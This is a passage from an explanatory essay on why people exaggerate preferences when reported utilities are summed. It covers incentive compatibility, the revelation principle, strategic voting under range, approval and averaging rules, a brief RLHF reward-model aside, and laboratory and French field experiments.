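# Why people exaggerate their preferences when reported utilities are added up, and what mechanism design can do about it

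## Reported utilities, mechanisms and truthful reporting

Preference aggregation turns several people's preferences into one decision that applies to all of them. Elections do this by counting votes. A utilitarian rule uses more information. Each person reports a number for how much they value each option, and the option with the highest total wins. A few people with a lot at stake can then outweigh a larger group who barely mind. But the totals depend on what people choose to report, which may differ from what they actually value. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies which rules give people a reason to report truthfully and what a group must give up to use them.

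Suppose three neighbours, Ada, Ben and Cleo, own a courtyard together and must choose one use for it. Each writes down a rating from 0 to 10 for each possible use.

| | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 10 | 4 | 3 | 17 |
| Playground | 8 | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| Parking | 2 | 6 | 6 | 14 |

Two of the three neighbours rank parking first, so a majority vote would choose the car park. The utilitarian rule picks the garden because Ada rates it 8 points above parking, while Ben and Cleo rate parking only 2 and 3 points above the garden. The size of such a gap is the intensity of a preference. If all nine numbers are true, the garden also gives the highest social welfare, which is the sum of people's true utilities. But nobody can check the numbers, and Ben could have got the car park by reporting 10 for parking instead of 6.

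### What the numbers measure

An ordinal utility function uses numbers only to record an order. Ada's 10, 8 and 2 could become 3, 2 and 1, or 1,000, 8 and 2, and the order would be the same. Adding up ordinal utilities makes no sense, because the total would depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. A utilitarian rule needs cardinal utility, in which the sizes of the gaps between the numbers are also meaningful.

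Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure those gaps with lotteries, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry explains step by step. Ada chooses between the playground for certain and a lottery that yields the garden with some probability and parking otherwise, and we vary the probability until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the garden's probability is three quarters, the playground lies three quarters of the way up from parking to the garden. With parking at 2 and the garden at 10, the playground must get 8, since ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 2 = 8. The economist Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gave a related test for comparing two gaps. By this test, if Ada prefers the playground for certain to a coin toss between the garden and parking, the step from parking to playground matters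 more to her than the step from playground to garden. Both methods assume that people rank lotteries by expected utility (each outcome's utility times its probability, summed), and some common patterns of choice violate that assumption.

Preferences over lotteries do not determine a zero or a unit for utility. If parking were set at 0 and the garden at 1, the playground would be at 0.75, and these numbers would describe Ada's preferences just as well as 2, 10 and 8 do. In general, if u represents someone's preferences over lotteries, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b. Celsius and Fahrenheit similarly measure the same temperatures with different zeros and degree sizes, and neither scale is more correct than the other.

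This freedom is harmless for one person, but it can decide the result when utilities are summed across people. If we halve all of Ada's numbers, to 5, 4 and 1, her preferences stay the same, including which lotteries she would accept. Yet the totals become 12 for the garden, 11 for the playground and 13 for parking, so the car park wins. Adding 3 to each of her original numbers would raise all three totals by 3 and leave the garden ahead. As Harsanyi pointed out, a utilitarian rule therefore needs a common unit but not a common zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry gives the exact condition, called interpersonal unit comparability. Multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number, and shifting each person's by a separate constant, changes none of the information that counts.

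People have long disputed whether a common unit exists. Lionel Robbins, the economist who did most to spread doubt about it, argued in 1932 that utility can't be meaningfully compared between people. Harsanyi thought this doubt was greatly exaggerated. Someone with a spare concert ticket can meaningfully ask which friend would enjoy it most, even if they get the answer wrong. But Harsanyi conceded that we may be unable to judge some cases, such as how much pleasure admirers of a very esoteric art form get from it.

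Even if Harsanyi was right, the neighbours' problem remains. When everybody uses a scale from 0 to 10, Ada's 10 may still stand for a lifelong dream and Ben's for a mild convenience. A rule that uses only reports cannot distinguish a person who cares a great deal from one who just writes large numbers.

### Harsanyi's reason for adding

Harsanyi (1955) gave a reason to add utilities rather than combine them in some other way. He showed that the moral ranking of risky prospects must follow a weighted sum of individual utilities if that ranking and each person's own ranking obey expected utility theory, and if a prospect that is at least as good for everyone and better for someone is always morally better. The intuition is that a coin toss that treats both of two people or neither gives each the same chance of treatment as a coin toss that treats exactly one of them. The two tosses are therefore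 equally good, which is possible only if the value of treating both equals the sum of the values of treating each alone. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) illustrates this with gifts of fruit.

Since the unit of each person's utility scale is arbitrary, one can build the weights into the scales and speak of a plain sum, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk do. This shows that suitable scales exist, but it provides no method for finding them from people's reports.

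Amartya Sen and John Weymark also objected that utilities derived from lotteries need not measure well-being, so a sum of them need not be what utilitarians wanted to maximise. Greaves replies in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that "well-being" probably had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory gave it one, which would make the dispute largely verbal. The dispute makes little difference to the problem of honest reporting, because people can misreport whatever quantity a rule adds up.

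### Mechanisms and two standards of honesty

A mechanism is a rule that turns everyone's reports into an outcome, and sometimes into payments. The idea goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz. In 1960, according to the Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), he described a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule set in advance assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. In 1972 he added the notion of incentive compatibility. A mechanism is incentive compatible when it is in the participants' own interests to report honestly. Hurwicz shared the 2007 economics prize with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, who developed the theory.

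Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, gives an example of how simply asking people can fail. An energy authority must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. The fuel that both would find acceptable is oil in the first of two possible states of the world and gas in the second. Alice and Bob know which state holds, but the authority does not. It asks them, planning to choose oil if both report the first state, choose gas if both report the second, and toss a coin if they disagree. Alice prefers gas in either state, so she always reports the second. Bob always prefers oil, so he always reports the first. The authority therefore tosses a coin every time and chooses the right fuel half the time.

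Maskin's alternative has Alice choose "top" or "bottom" while Bob chooses "left" or "right". Top-left yields oil, top-right coal, bottom-left nuclear power and bottom-right gas. Given their rankings of the four fuels, in the first state Bob does best with left whatever Alice does, so Alice does best with top, and the result is oil. In the second state Alice does best with bottom whatever Bob does, so Bob does best with right, and the result is gas. The authority gets the fuel it wants in both states, although it never learns the state directly and neither consumer cares about its goal.

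Economists use a stricter and a looser standard of honesty for mechanisms that ask people to report their preferences. A mechanism is strategyproof, or dominant-strategy incentive compatible, if no one can ever do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, since a vote for the option one likes less can only help that option. With three or more options, impossibility theorems show that very few mechanisms are strategyproof. A mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible if telling the truth is best for each person on average, given their beliefs about the others' preferences and assuming the others are truthful too.

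A bargaining example from Myerson (2007), *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, shows how much the standards can differ. An object is worth either $0 or $80 to its seller and either $20 or $100 to a buyer. Each trader knows only their own value and thinks the other's two possible values are equally likely. A mediator collects reports and, whenever the buyer's reported value is higher than the seller's, recommends a sale at the price halfway between them. If the buyer is honest, a seller with a value of $0 who reports it will sell at $10 or $50, for an average profit of $30. The same seller earns more by claiming $80, because the object then sells only half the time but at $90, for an average profit of $45.

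Myerson then alters the plan. When exactly one trader is reluctant (a seller at $80 or a buyer at $20), the sale goes through with probability 5/6, at a price equal to the reluctant trader's own value. Two eager traders still deal at $50. Now the seller with a value of $0 expects $33.33 whether he is honest or lies, so lying gains him nothing, and the same holds for the buyer with a value of $100. The plan is Bayesian incentive compatible. It is not strategyproof, because the same seller, if he found out beforehand that the buyer had reported $100, would get $50 by being honest and an average of about $67 by claiming $80. To remove the gain from lying, the plan also lets a worthwhile sale fall through one time in twelve.

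### The revelation principle

Mechanisms can include several rounds, secret bids, or votes on what to vote on, and the possible designs are endless. The revelation principle makes it unnecessary to search them all. If a mechanism yields an outcome in equilibrium, meaning that no participant could gain by changing only their own strategy, then a mechanism that asks people for their preferences can yield the same outcome, with truthful reporting as an equilibrium. Allan Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, and by the end of the decade several economists, including Maskin and Myerson, had extended it to the Bayesian case.

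In any equilibrium of a game, each person's strategy determines their move from their true preferences. We can build a new rule that asks people to report their preferences, applies each person's strategy to their report, and plays the resulting moves in the old game. If everyone reports truthfully, the outcome is the same as in the original equilibrium. Nobody gains by lying to the new rule, or in Myerson's phrase, "nobody can gain by lying to himself", because a lie would only make the rule play a different move for the liar, and no other move was an improvement in the old game.

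The Nobel Prize account illustrates this with Erika, who may sell a piano to Peter. Both name a price at the same time, and if Peter's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. Erika names more than the piano is worth to her, and Peter names less than it is worth to him. If their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then in the best equilibrium with linear bidding they trade only when Peter values the piano at least ¼ more than Erika does. The truthful version of this game asks for their real values, allows a trade only when the difference is at least ¼, and sets the price that their bids in the original game would have set. Erika and Peter can now be honest, but the sales that bluffing prevented are still lost because the new rule reproduces the outcome of the original game.

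The revelation principle does not itself repair a bad outcome, but is mainly useful for narrowing the search for a remedy for exaggeration. If no truthful mechanism can reach a goal, no mechanism can reach it in equilibrium, so it is enough to search among rules under which telling the truth is an equilibrium.

A strategyproof rule can also have equilibria in which people lie. Suppose all three neighbours prefer the garden to parking, but all three vote for parking. Parking wins by three votes to none. No voter is pivotal, meaning that no one could alter the result by changing only their own vote, so no one gains by switching alone. The votes are therefore an equilibrium, even though all three neighbours get the outcome they like less. From 1977 onwards, Maskin studied when a designer can find a mechanism whose equilibria are all good, in work known as implementation theory. The construction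 behind the revelation principle also requires a mediator whom everyone trusts and who hears each person in private. In the altered bargaining plan, a single leaked report was enough to make lying advantageous.

### Comparisons in place of numbers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used method for training language models, people usually report their preferences by choosing between two outputs rather than by giving numbers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. People called labelers see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a function r that scores outputs by how much people are predicted to like them. Scores are usually linked to choices by the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the chance that a labeler picks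 output A over output B as 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so the zero of r is as arbitrary as the zero of Ada's scale, but the unit of r is set by the formula's assumption about how noisy people's choices are. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring outputs, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Because a single r is fitted to all the labelers' choices, fitting it averages out their mistakes if they disagree only through carelessness, but Halpern and colleagues stress that it is preference aggregation if they want different things.

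## Why exaggeration pays when reports are added up

Suppose Ann, Bo and Cy must choose between two options, A and B. Ann values A 6 points more than B. Bo values B 4 points more than A, and Cy values B 1 point more. If we count preferences for A as positive, the true numbers are +6, −4 and −1. They add up to +1, so A wins if everyone is honest, and social welfare is 1 point higher than under B.

Bo can overturn this result alone. The other two reports add up to +5, so the total is negative if he reports anything below −5. If he reports −10, the total is −5 and B wins. Bo gains 4 points, Cy gains 1 and Ann loses 6, so welfare falls by 1, and Bo pays nothing for Ann's loss.

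Ann can exaggerate too. If reports have no upper limit, she can answer with +12 and make A win by 1 point, Bo can then report −20, and so on. This contest has no equilibrium. If B is winning, Ann could do better by reporting a larger number. If A is winning, Bo or Cy could do better by reporting a more negative one. If the total is exactly zero, any of them could break the tie in their own favor.

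A cap on reports, say 10 in either direction, stops the escalation. Whatever the others report, no one can do better than to report the full 10 for their own side, because a more extreme report can only help that side win. Ann reports +10, and Bo and Cy both report −10. The total is −10, so B wins, even though it has the lower welfare. Because all three reports are the same size, adding them up is now equivalent to majority rule, and Cy's mild preference counts as much as Ann's strong one.

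A cap does little to protect honest people from a single exaggerator. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) describes an election in which 98 of 99 voters prefer A to B, yet B wins by two points because the remaining voter gives B the top rating and A the bottom one. On a scale from 0 to 100, this happens if, for instance, each of the 98 rates A 1 point above B. Between two options, every voter gains influence by going to the extremes, except the few whose honest ratings are already at the top for one option and at the bottom for the other.

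### Several options scored from 0 to 1

With three or more options, a voter also has to decide how to score the ones in the middle. Raising a middle option's score helps it against options the voter likes less, but also against options the voter likes more. The best score therefore depends on which options it is likely to be close to in the final totals.

Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, built a model of elections around voters' beliefs about which pairs of candidates are in contention for victory. Let s(i) be the score that a voter gives to option i, and u(i) the voter's true utility if i wins. The ballot matters only if it makes or breaks a tie for first place. Assume that the chance of its changing the winner from j to i is p(i,j) × (s(i) − s(j)), where p(i,j) measures how likely a near-tie between i and j is. The expected gain from this pair of options is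 then

p(i,j) × (s(i) − s(j)) × (u(i) − u(j)).

The formula also covers a ballot that scores j above i, because both brackets then describe a change in the opposite direction. If we add up this gain over all pairs and collect the terms that contain s(i), each extra unit of score for option i is worth

G(i) = the sum, over all rivals j, of p(i,j) × (u(i) − u(j)).

The expected gain from the whole ballot is the sum of s(i) × G(i). G(i) does not depend on the scores, so the gain is linear in each score. The best score is therefore 1 if G(i) is positive and 0 if it is negative. A score in between does equally well only when G(i) is zero.

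A voter should give an option the maximum score if they value it more than the average of its rivals, with each rival weighted by how likely it is to tie with that option. How strongly the voter prefers some options to others affects this comparison, but the comparison only determines whether the score is the maximum or the minimum.

Suppose a town must choose between a garden, a playground and a car park. A third of the residents have Ada's utilities from the courtyard example, a third have Ben's and a third have Cleo's. Ada's are 10 for the garden, 8 for the playground and 2 for the car park, so an honest ballot that uses the whole scale gives 1, 0.75 and 0. If a tie between the playground and the car park is twice as likely as one between the playground and the garden, we can take the smaller chance as the unit. G for the playground is then 2 × (8 − 2) + 1 × (8 − 10) = 10, so Ada should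 score it 1. If polls instead put the garden and the playground so far ahead that a tie between them is nine times as likely as one between the playground and the car park, G is 1 × (8 − 2) + 9 × (8 − 10) = −12, and her best score for the playground is 0. Her preferences are the same in both cases, and her honest score of 0.75 isn't the best one in either.

The derivation assumes that Ada cares only about which option wins, that three-way ties are rare enough to ignore, and that the electorate is so large that her chance of changing the winner is proportional to the difference between her scores. Whether real voters calculate like this is an empirical question. Smith (2005), in *Strategy in Range Voting and COAF voting systems*, reaches the same conclusion from these assumptions, and also for elections in which each option is vastly more likely to win than the next. In both cases, the ballot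 he derives may do negligibly worse than the best one. He also shows that a voter who knows every other ballot can do no better than to give 1 to her favorite among the options that can still win and to every option she likes more, and 0 to the rest.

### Why a finer scale makes little difference

Núñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, prove that in large elections it makes no strategic difference whether voters score each option from 0 to 100 or give each a plain yes or no. Their theorem covers additive rules, under which each ballot is a list of points and the option with the most points wins. They call a ballot extremal if it gives the options different amounts of points and is not a weighted average of other permitted ballots. If two additive rules have the same extremal ballots, apart from a change of scale, they are strategically equivalent, meaning that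 every equilibrium under one has a counterpart under the other with the same likely winners. In an equilibrium, voters cast the ballots that are best for them given their beliefs about likely ties, and the result is consistent with those beliefs.

The proof starts with an equilibrium in which a group of voters casts a ballot halfway between two others. Because the expected gain is linear in the ballot, the gain from the halfway ballot is the average of the gains from the other two. Neither can be better than the ballot the group chose, so all three are equally good. Half of the group can therefore switch to one and half to the other without losing anything. No option's expected total changes, so everyone's beliefs about ties are still correct and nobody else has a reason to change their vote. We can repeat this until only extremal ballots remain.

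On a scale from 0 to 100, the extremal ballots give every option either 0 or 100. Dividing these scores by 100 gives the ballots of approval voting, in which people approve as many options as they like, so the two rules are equivalent. By the same theorem, cumulative voting, which lets people divide a fixed number of points among the options, is equivalent to ordinary voting for a single option. With two points and three options, for example, only ballots that put both points on one option are extremal. The ballot 1, 1, 0 is not, because it lies halfway between 2, 0, 0 and 0, 2, 0.

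Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, works out who wins when everyone votes this way. In his model each vote has a small chance of going unrecorded, so a tie is possible even when a poll shows a clear leader. With enough voters, the tie that matters most for any option is a tie with the expected winner. A voter therefore does best to approve every option they prefer to the expected winner, and to approve the expected winner too if they prefer it to the runner-up. Laslier proves that if some option would beat each of the others in a two-way majority vote, that option wins.

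In the town, two thirds of residents prefer parking to both the garden and the playground. If people expect parking to win, residents like Ada approve the garden and the playground, while those like Ben and Cleo approve only parking, so two thirds approve parking and it wins. Yet for every three residents, one of each kind, the garden is worth 17 points in total and parking only 14. As with Ann, Bo and Cy, strategic reports make adding up utilities work like a majority vote.

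### When a middling score is best

In a committee, a single ballot can have a large effect, and the chance of changing the winner no longer rises smoothly with the score. In Smith's example, a voter values options A, B and C at 10, 5 and 0. The voter knows that the other members' totals for A, B and C are either (1, 1.1, 1) or (0, 1.1, 1.2), but not which. The last column below assumes that the two cases are equally likely.

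| Voter's scores for A, B, C | Others' totals are 1, 1.1, 1 | Others' totals are 0, 1.1, 1.2 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | A wins | C wins | 5 |
| 1, 1, 0 | B wins | B wins | 5 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | A wins | B wins | 7.5 |

Option B overtakes C in one case if this voter scores it above 0.1, and stays behind A in the other if the voter scores it below 0.9. Any score between these limits gives the best possible result in both cases, and the honest score of 0.5 happens to be one of them.

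A voter's best score for an option can lie between the extremes and still differ from her honest score. In another of Smith's examples, the voter faces one ballot she knows and one that is completely random. She values the three options at 1, 0.832 and 0. In 25 million simulated elections, scoring the middle option at about 0.58 gave her the highest average utility, 0.851. Her honest score of 0.83 gave 0.844, and scores of 0 and 1 gave 0.836 and 0.835.

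Moderate scores can also be optimal when everyone votes strategically. Núñez and Laslier construct an equilibrium with seven voters who score three options 0, 1 or 2. One voter values A, B and C at 0, 6 and 1. The other six ballots give A 6 points and C 5, while B has 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability because one of those six voters chooses a ballot at random. She gives B the full 2 points. If she gives C 0 points, A usually wins, and her average utility is 1. If she gives C 2 points, C always wins, and her utility is also 1. If she gives C 1 point, C ties with A, and B joins the tie when the other ballots give it 4 points. Her average utility is then about 1.11.

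These exceptions seem to be fairly narrow, at least on the same coarse scale. Lomax and Smith list every close race between three options scored 0, 1 or 2, for a voter who values the top option at 20 and the bottom one at 0. They compare a moderate ballot, which gives the middle option 1 point, with exaggerated ballots, which give it 0 or 2. Their totals show that if near-ties always involve just two options, one of the exaggerated ballots is always at least as good as the moderate one. If each three-way pattern is as likely as each two-way pattern, the moderate ballot is best only when the middle option is worth between about 14.5 and 15.4. Núñez and Laslier's working paper *Overstating* also finds that voters in small electorates need not overstate, but that adding grades to the scale does not significantly change which options can win.

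### Overstating a gap and misstating an order

When Ada scores the garden 1, the playground 1 and parking 0, she overstates the gap between the playground and parking. Because the scale stops at 1, she also hides the gap between the garden and the playground. But she never scores an option above one she likes more. That would be a different kind of misreport, which seldom helps under a rule that adds freely chosen scores.

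With two options, a voter can't gain by scoring the one she likes less above the one she likes more, just as in a majority vote. With three, the formula for G rules out such a reversal in large elections. Every utility difference in G is positive for her favourite and negative for the option she likes least, so the favourite gets 1, the least-liked gets 0, and the middle option can at most equal one of them. With four options, a reversal is possible in principle. Suppose a voter values the options at 10, 6, 4 and 0. The likeliest ties are between the two best and between the two worst, each five times as likely as any other tie. For the option worth 6, G is 5 × (6 − 10) + (6 − 4) + (6 − 0) = −12. For the option worth 4, it is 5 × (4 − 0) + (4 − 10) + (4 − 6) = +12. The best ballot is therefore 1, 0, 1, 0, which places the third-best option above the second-best.

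This requires an unusual pattern of ties. It can't arise in Laslier's model, because a comparison involving the expected winner decides each option's score, and a voter who approves one option also approves everything she likes more. *How long is a piece of string?* (2017) proves that a voter who knows all the other approval ballots can also keep to her true order. She can start from any smallest best reply and approve more options until no gaps remain in her ranking. Approval voting is still not strategyproof, because how far down her ranking she should approve depends on what others do. Laslier also notes that equilibria with reversed orders can occur in approval games without the random recording errors, which he studied with De Sinopoli and Dutta.

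Voters gain from misstating their order of preference much more often when a rule ties points to ranks. Under the Borda count, a voter ranks the options and each gets points for its place, from 4 for first to 0 for last if there are five options. A voter can't give two options 4 points each, so the only way to widen the gap between two options is to move others in between. *Minimax is the best electoral system after all* (2016) describes the usual temptation, in which a voter who likes A best and B second, and sees B as the main threat to A, may rank B last.

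Smith works through an example with five options, listed here from most to least likely to win. The last row shows his procedure applied to freely chosen scores.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True utility | 40 | 60 | 25 | 75 | 10 |
| Honest Borda points | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Best Borda points | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Best scores from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A and B are the front-runners, so the voter puts the largest possible gap between them, giving B 4 points and A 0. C, which the voter likes less than A, gets the lowest remaining score, 1, and D, which the voter prefers to A, gets the highest, 3. That leaves 2 points for E, so the voter's least favourite scores above A and C. With freely chosen scores, the voter can give B and D the maximum and the other three 0, which creates some ties but never places a candidate above one the voter prefers.

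### Averaging

Groups that choose a quantity, such as a budget or a tax rate, often take the mean of the figures people propose. If each person's loss is the square of the distance between the result and their own target, the mean of honest reports gives the smallest total loss, so averaging is the utilitarian rule. But people again have a reason to exaggerate. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, point out that some tax systems use averaging. In France, for example, firms choose which schools or training programmes receive their training tax. If there are two possible uses, the share of the money going to one is the average of the firms' choices, weighted by how much each firm pays.

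Suppose five people want 20, 30, 40, 60 and 90 on a scale from 0 to 100. The mean of their honest reports is 48. The person who wants 60 would need to report 120 to bring the mean up to 60, so her best report is 100, which raises the mean to 56. A person's best report in a group of five is five times their target minus the sum of the other reports, or the nearest end of the scale if that number lies outside it. If each of the five revises their report once, the mean moves as follows.

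| Who revises | New report | New mean |
|---|---|---|
| The person who wants 60 | 100 | 56 |
| The person who wants 40 | 0 | 48 |
| The person who wants 30 | 0 | 42 |
| The person who wants 20 | 0 | 38 |
| The person who wants 90 | 100 | 40 |

All five reports are now at an extreme, the outcome is 40, and nobody can gain by changing their report. The person who wants 60 exaggerated first, but she ends up further from her target than if everyone had been honest. The total squared loss has risen from 3,080 to 3,400.

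Renault and Trannoy show that the outcome of such a game always has this form. In equilibrium, anyone who wants more than the outcome must report 100, since otherwise they could gain by raising the mean a little. Likewise, anyone who wants less must report 0. Only people whose target equals the outcome can report something in between. For example, if the third person wanted 45 instead of 40, she would report 25 and get 45, while the other four stayed at the extremes. In *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a version for more general weighted sums and for choices with several dimensions. If all targets differ, at most one person avoids the extremes, and that person gets exactly what they want.

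The equilibrium outcome is also unique. Suppose one equilibrium gave 40 and another gave 50. In the equilibrium at 50, only people who want at least 50 report more than 0. In the equilibrium at 40, these people all want more than the outcome, so they all report 100. The mean at 40 would then be at least as high as the mean at 50, which is impossible. The same argument works for any two outcomes.

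Renault and Trannoy also give a formula for the outcome when everyone has equal weight. It is the median of the five targets and the four numbers 20, 40, 60 and 80, which are the means if one, two, three or four people report 100 and the rest report 0. Here that median is 40. Moving a target doesn't change the outcome unless the target crosses to the other side of it. If the person who wants 90 wanted 65 instead, the honest mean would fall from 48 to 43, but the equilibrium would still be 40.

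In a large group with equal weights, the outcome on a scale from 0 to 100 settles at the number x for which x percent of people want more than x. *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) uses this to calculate how far exaggeration can move the result. If m is the honest mean as a fraction of the scale, the outcome lies between 1 − √(1 − m) and √m. With an honest mean of 50, it lies between about 29 and 71. The paper describes this gap of 21 points as the largest possible, but its formula allows slightly more when the mean is off-centre. For example, if half the people want 0 and the other half want 50, the honest mean is 25. The people who want 0 can't report anything lower, but those who want 50 can report 100, so the outcome is 50, which is 25 points above the honest mean.

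People do not need to know each other's targets to gain from exaggerating. Li and colleagues analyse a version of the game in which each person knows only their own target and the distribution of the others' targets. In that version, if a person's report has weight w in the average, a change of 1 in their target changes their best report by 1/w until it reaches an end of the scale, so people with less influence exaggerate more. With five people and targets spread evenly from 0 to 100, everyone who wants 40 or less reports 0 and everyone who wants 60 or more reports 100. With a hundred people, only those whose targets lie between 49.5 and 50.5 report anything other than 0 or 100.

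## Whether people exaggerate, and what it costs

To test whether people exaggerate, researchers need to know what those people really want. In a laboratory, an experimenter can assign each participant a target, pay them more the closer the group's decision comes to it, and compare their report with the target. Marchese and Montefiori (2011) ran such an experiment in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, with groups that set the quantity of a public good by averaging their members' votes. Theory predicts extreme votes under this rule, and *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) reports that the experiment's results broadly agree.

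Puppe and Rollmann put 120 people, mainly students in Karlsruhe, into groups of five that had to divide 100 units of money among three public projects. Each participant had a target division, such as 20, 20 and 60. Half the groups used the mean of the five proposals, and the other half used a "normalized median", which takes the median proposal for each project and scales the three medians to add up to 100. For each set of targets, a group voted five times when members knew only their own targets and three times when they could see everyone's.

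Under the mean rule, 21% of votes were honest in the first round and 2% in the fifth, excluding the one role in which honesty was the predicted best vote. About 36% of all votes matched the predicted equilibrium exactly, and 49% came within 10% of it. For nearly every participant, the equilibrium vote put all 100 units on a single project. People matched the equilibrium less often when the best vote was hard to find. In one set of targets, where two of the five participants had to back a project other than the one their target favoured most, only 11% of votes matched it.

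Honesty was also uncommon under the normalized median, at 19% of votes. This is far lower than one might expect, since the median is strategyproof when there is a single quantity to choose and everyone prefers results closer to their own target. But most participants could not move the median, and many different votes served them equally well. About 60% of votes were best replies to honest votes by the others, though most of these best replies were not honest. When all targets were known, participants whose vote could decide the outcome were honest 42% of the time, against 19% for the rest. Some participants wrote afterwards that they had "tried to irritate the others". Block (2014), in a doctoral thesis on the single-quantity case, also found that people with no influence on the result often misreported.

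With three projects, the normalized median is not strategyproof, and a lie that helps the liar can look odd. Suppose the five targets are (20, 20, 60), (10, 65, 25), (10, 8, 82), (70, 10, 20) and (5, 10, 85). If everyone is honest, the medians are 10, 10 and 60, which are scaled up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75 so that they total 100. The first participant wants only 60 for the third project, and she can get exactly her target by proposing 35, 35 and 30. The medians become 10, 10 and 30, and doubling them gives 20, 20 and 60. No participant in such a role found this lie, even though all the targets were displayed.

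The mean rule also produced worse decisions. Participants earned an average of 33.3 points per round under the mean and 39.3 under the normalized median. When participants knew all the targets, 65% of outcomes under the mean were Pareto efficient (no alternative would have made someone better off without making someone else worse off), compared with 89% under the median. Puppe and Rollmann had chosen the targets so that both rules had the same main equilibrium outcome. The difference therefore came from how people departed from equilibrium, and it could be larger or smaller with other sets of targets.

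A common compromise is to discard the highest and lowest reports before averaging, but this does little to make people report honestly. *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023) shows in theory and in an experiment that people keep polarizing their reports unless the trimming is very heavy. In the limiting case, only the middle report, the median, remains. Trimming still raised average payoffs, even though people kept polarizing.

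Laboratory elections have produced similar results. Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues (2010), in *Strategic, Sincere, and Heuristics Voting under Four Election Rules*, found that strategic calculation predicted individual votes very well in one-round and approval elections but poorly in two-round ones. When the calculation was too hard, people used rules of thumb or just voted for what they liked.

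### French voters grading presidential candidates

Real voters with real opinions behave quite differently, at least when nothing depends on their ballots. During the French presidential elections of 2012 and 2017, researchers asked people who had just voted to vote again under other rules, next to the official polling stations. In 2012, 2,340 of the 4,319 invited voters took part. In 2017, 661 people took part in Hérouville, a town in Normandy, and 1,016 in Strasbourg. Everyone filled in an approval ballot and one that graded each candidate on a numerical scale.

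*Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2020) reports how the Hérouville voters used two randomly assigned scales.

| Share of voters who | Scale 0 to 3 | Scale 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| gave all eleven candidates an end grade | 11.7% | 4.5% |
| gave all five main candidates an end grade | 18% | 8.7% |
| used the full range of the scale | 83.5% | 65.0% |

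A voter trying to influence the result should nearly always give each candidate the highest or lowest grade. Middling grades for candidates with no chance of winning don't reduce that voter's influence, so the second row is the fairer test. Even there, more than four fifths of voters departed from the prediction. On the longer scale, about a third also gave up influence by never giving anyone a 5, apparently because they thought no candidate deserved it. A voter whose highest grade is 3 can put at most 3 points between two candidates, while one who uses the full scale can put 5.

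Intermediate grades were much rarer for candidates who divided the electorate. Among voters who did not approve of Emmanuel Macron, 45% still gave him an intermediate grade on the 0 to 5 scale, compared with 7% for Marine Le Pen among voters who did not approve of her. An all-or-nothing grade may therefore honestly express strong dislike, and even the small shares in the table may overstate how many people were strategic.

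The numbers printed on the ballot also influenced the grades. For a voter who only wants to affect the result, the scales 0, 1, 2 and −1, 0, 1 are equivalent, because adding a constant to every grade doesn't change the differences between candidates. But *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 2012 the average grade was 0.56 on the first scale and 0.82 on the second, after adding 1 to the second to make them comparable. Le Pen came fifth of ten candidates on the first scale and eighth on the second. Part of this was an artefact of counting blanks as 0, which is the lowest grade on the first scale and the middle grade on the second.

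The 2017 experiment removed this flaw by counting blanks as the lowest grade on every scale, and it assigned the scales at random within the same polling stations. Little-known candidates still scored higher when the scale included a negative grade. On the three-step scales in Strasbourg, for example, François Asselineau's adjusted average rose from 0.20 to 0.36, while Le Pen's rose only from 0.15 to 0.18. Voters seem reluctant to give −1 to a candidate they know nothing against.

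A longer scale mattered less. When Baujard and colleagues grouped the 2012 grades from the 0 to 20 scale into three equal bands, the share of grades in each band was within about one percentage point of the share for the matching grade on the 0, 1, 2 scale. Voters did use the intermediate grades, and more than half of all grades lay strictly between 0 and 20. They often chose 5, 10 or 15, perhaps because French schools mark work out of 20.

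None of these ballots counted, and people took part voluntarily. Most were also using an unfamiliar rule for the first time, whereas the Karlsruhe participants had several rounds to learn. Baujard and colleagues expect more strategic voting if such a rule were adopted, because parties and the media would explain how to use it. People may also treat their own opinions differently from targets that an experimenter assigns. Igersheim, Baujard and colleagues (2016), in *Individual Behavior under Evaluative Voting*, compared paid laboratory votes with the 2012 ballots and found that people used different scales in similar ways in the laboratory, but not when grading real politicians.

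### Surveys about public goods

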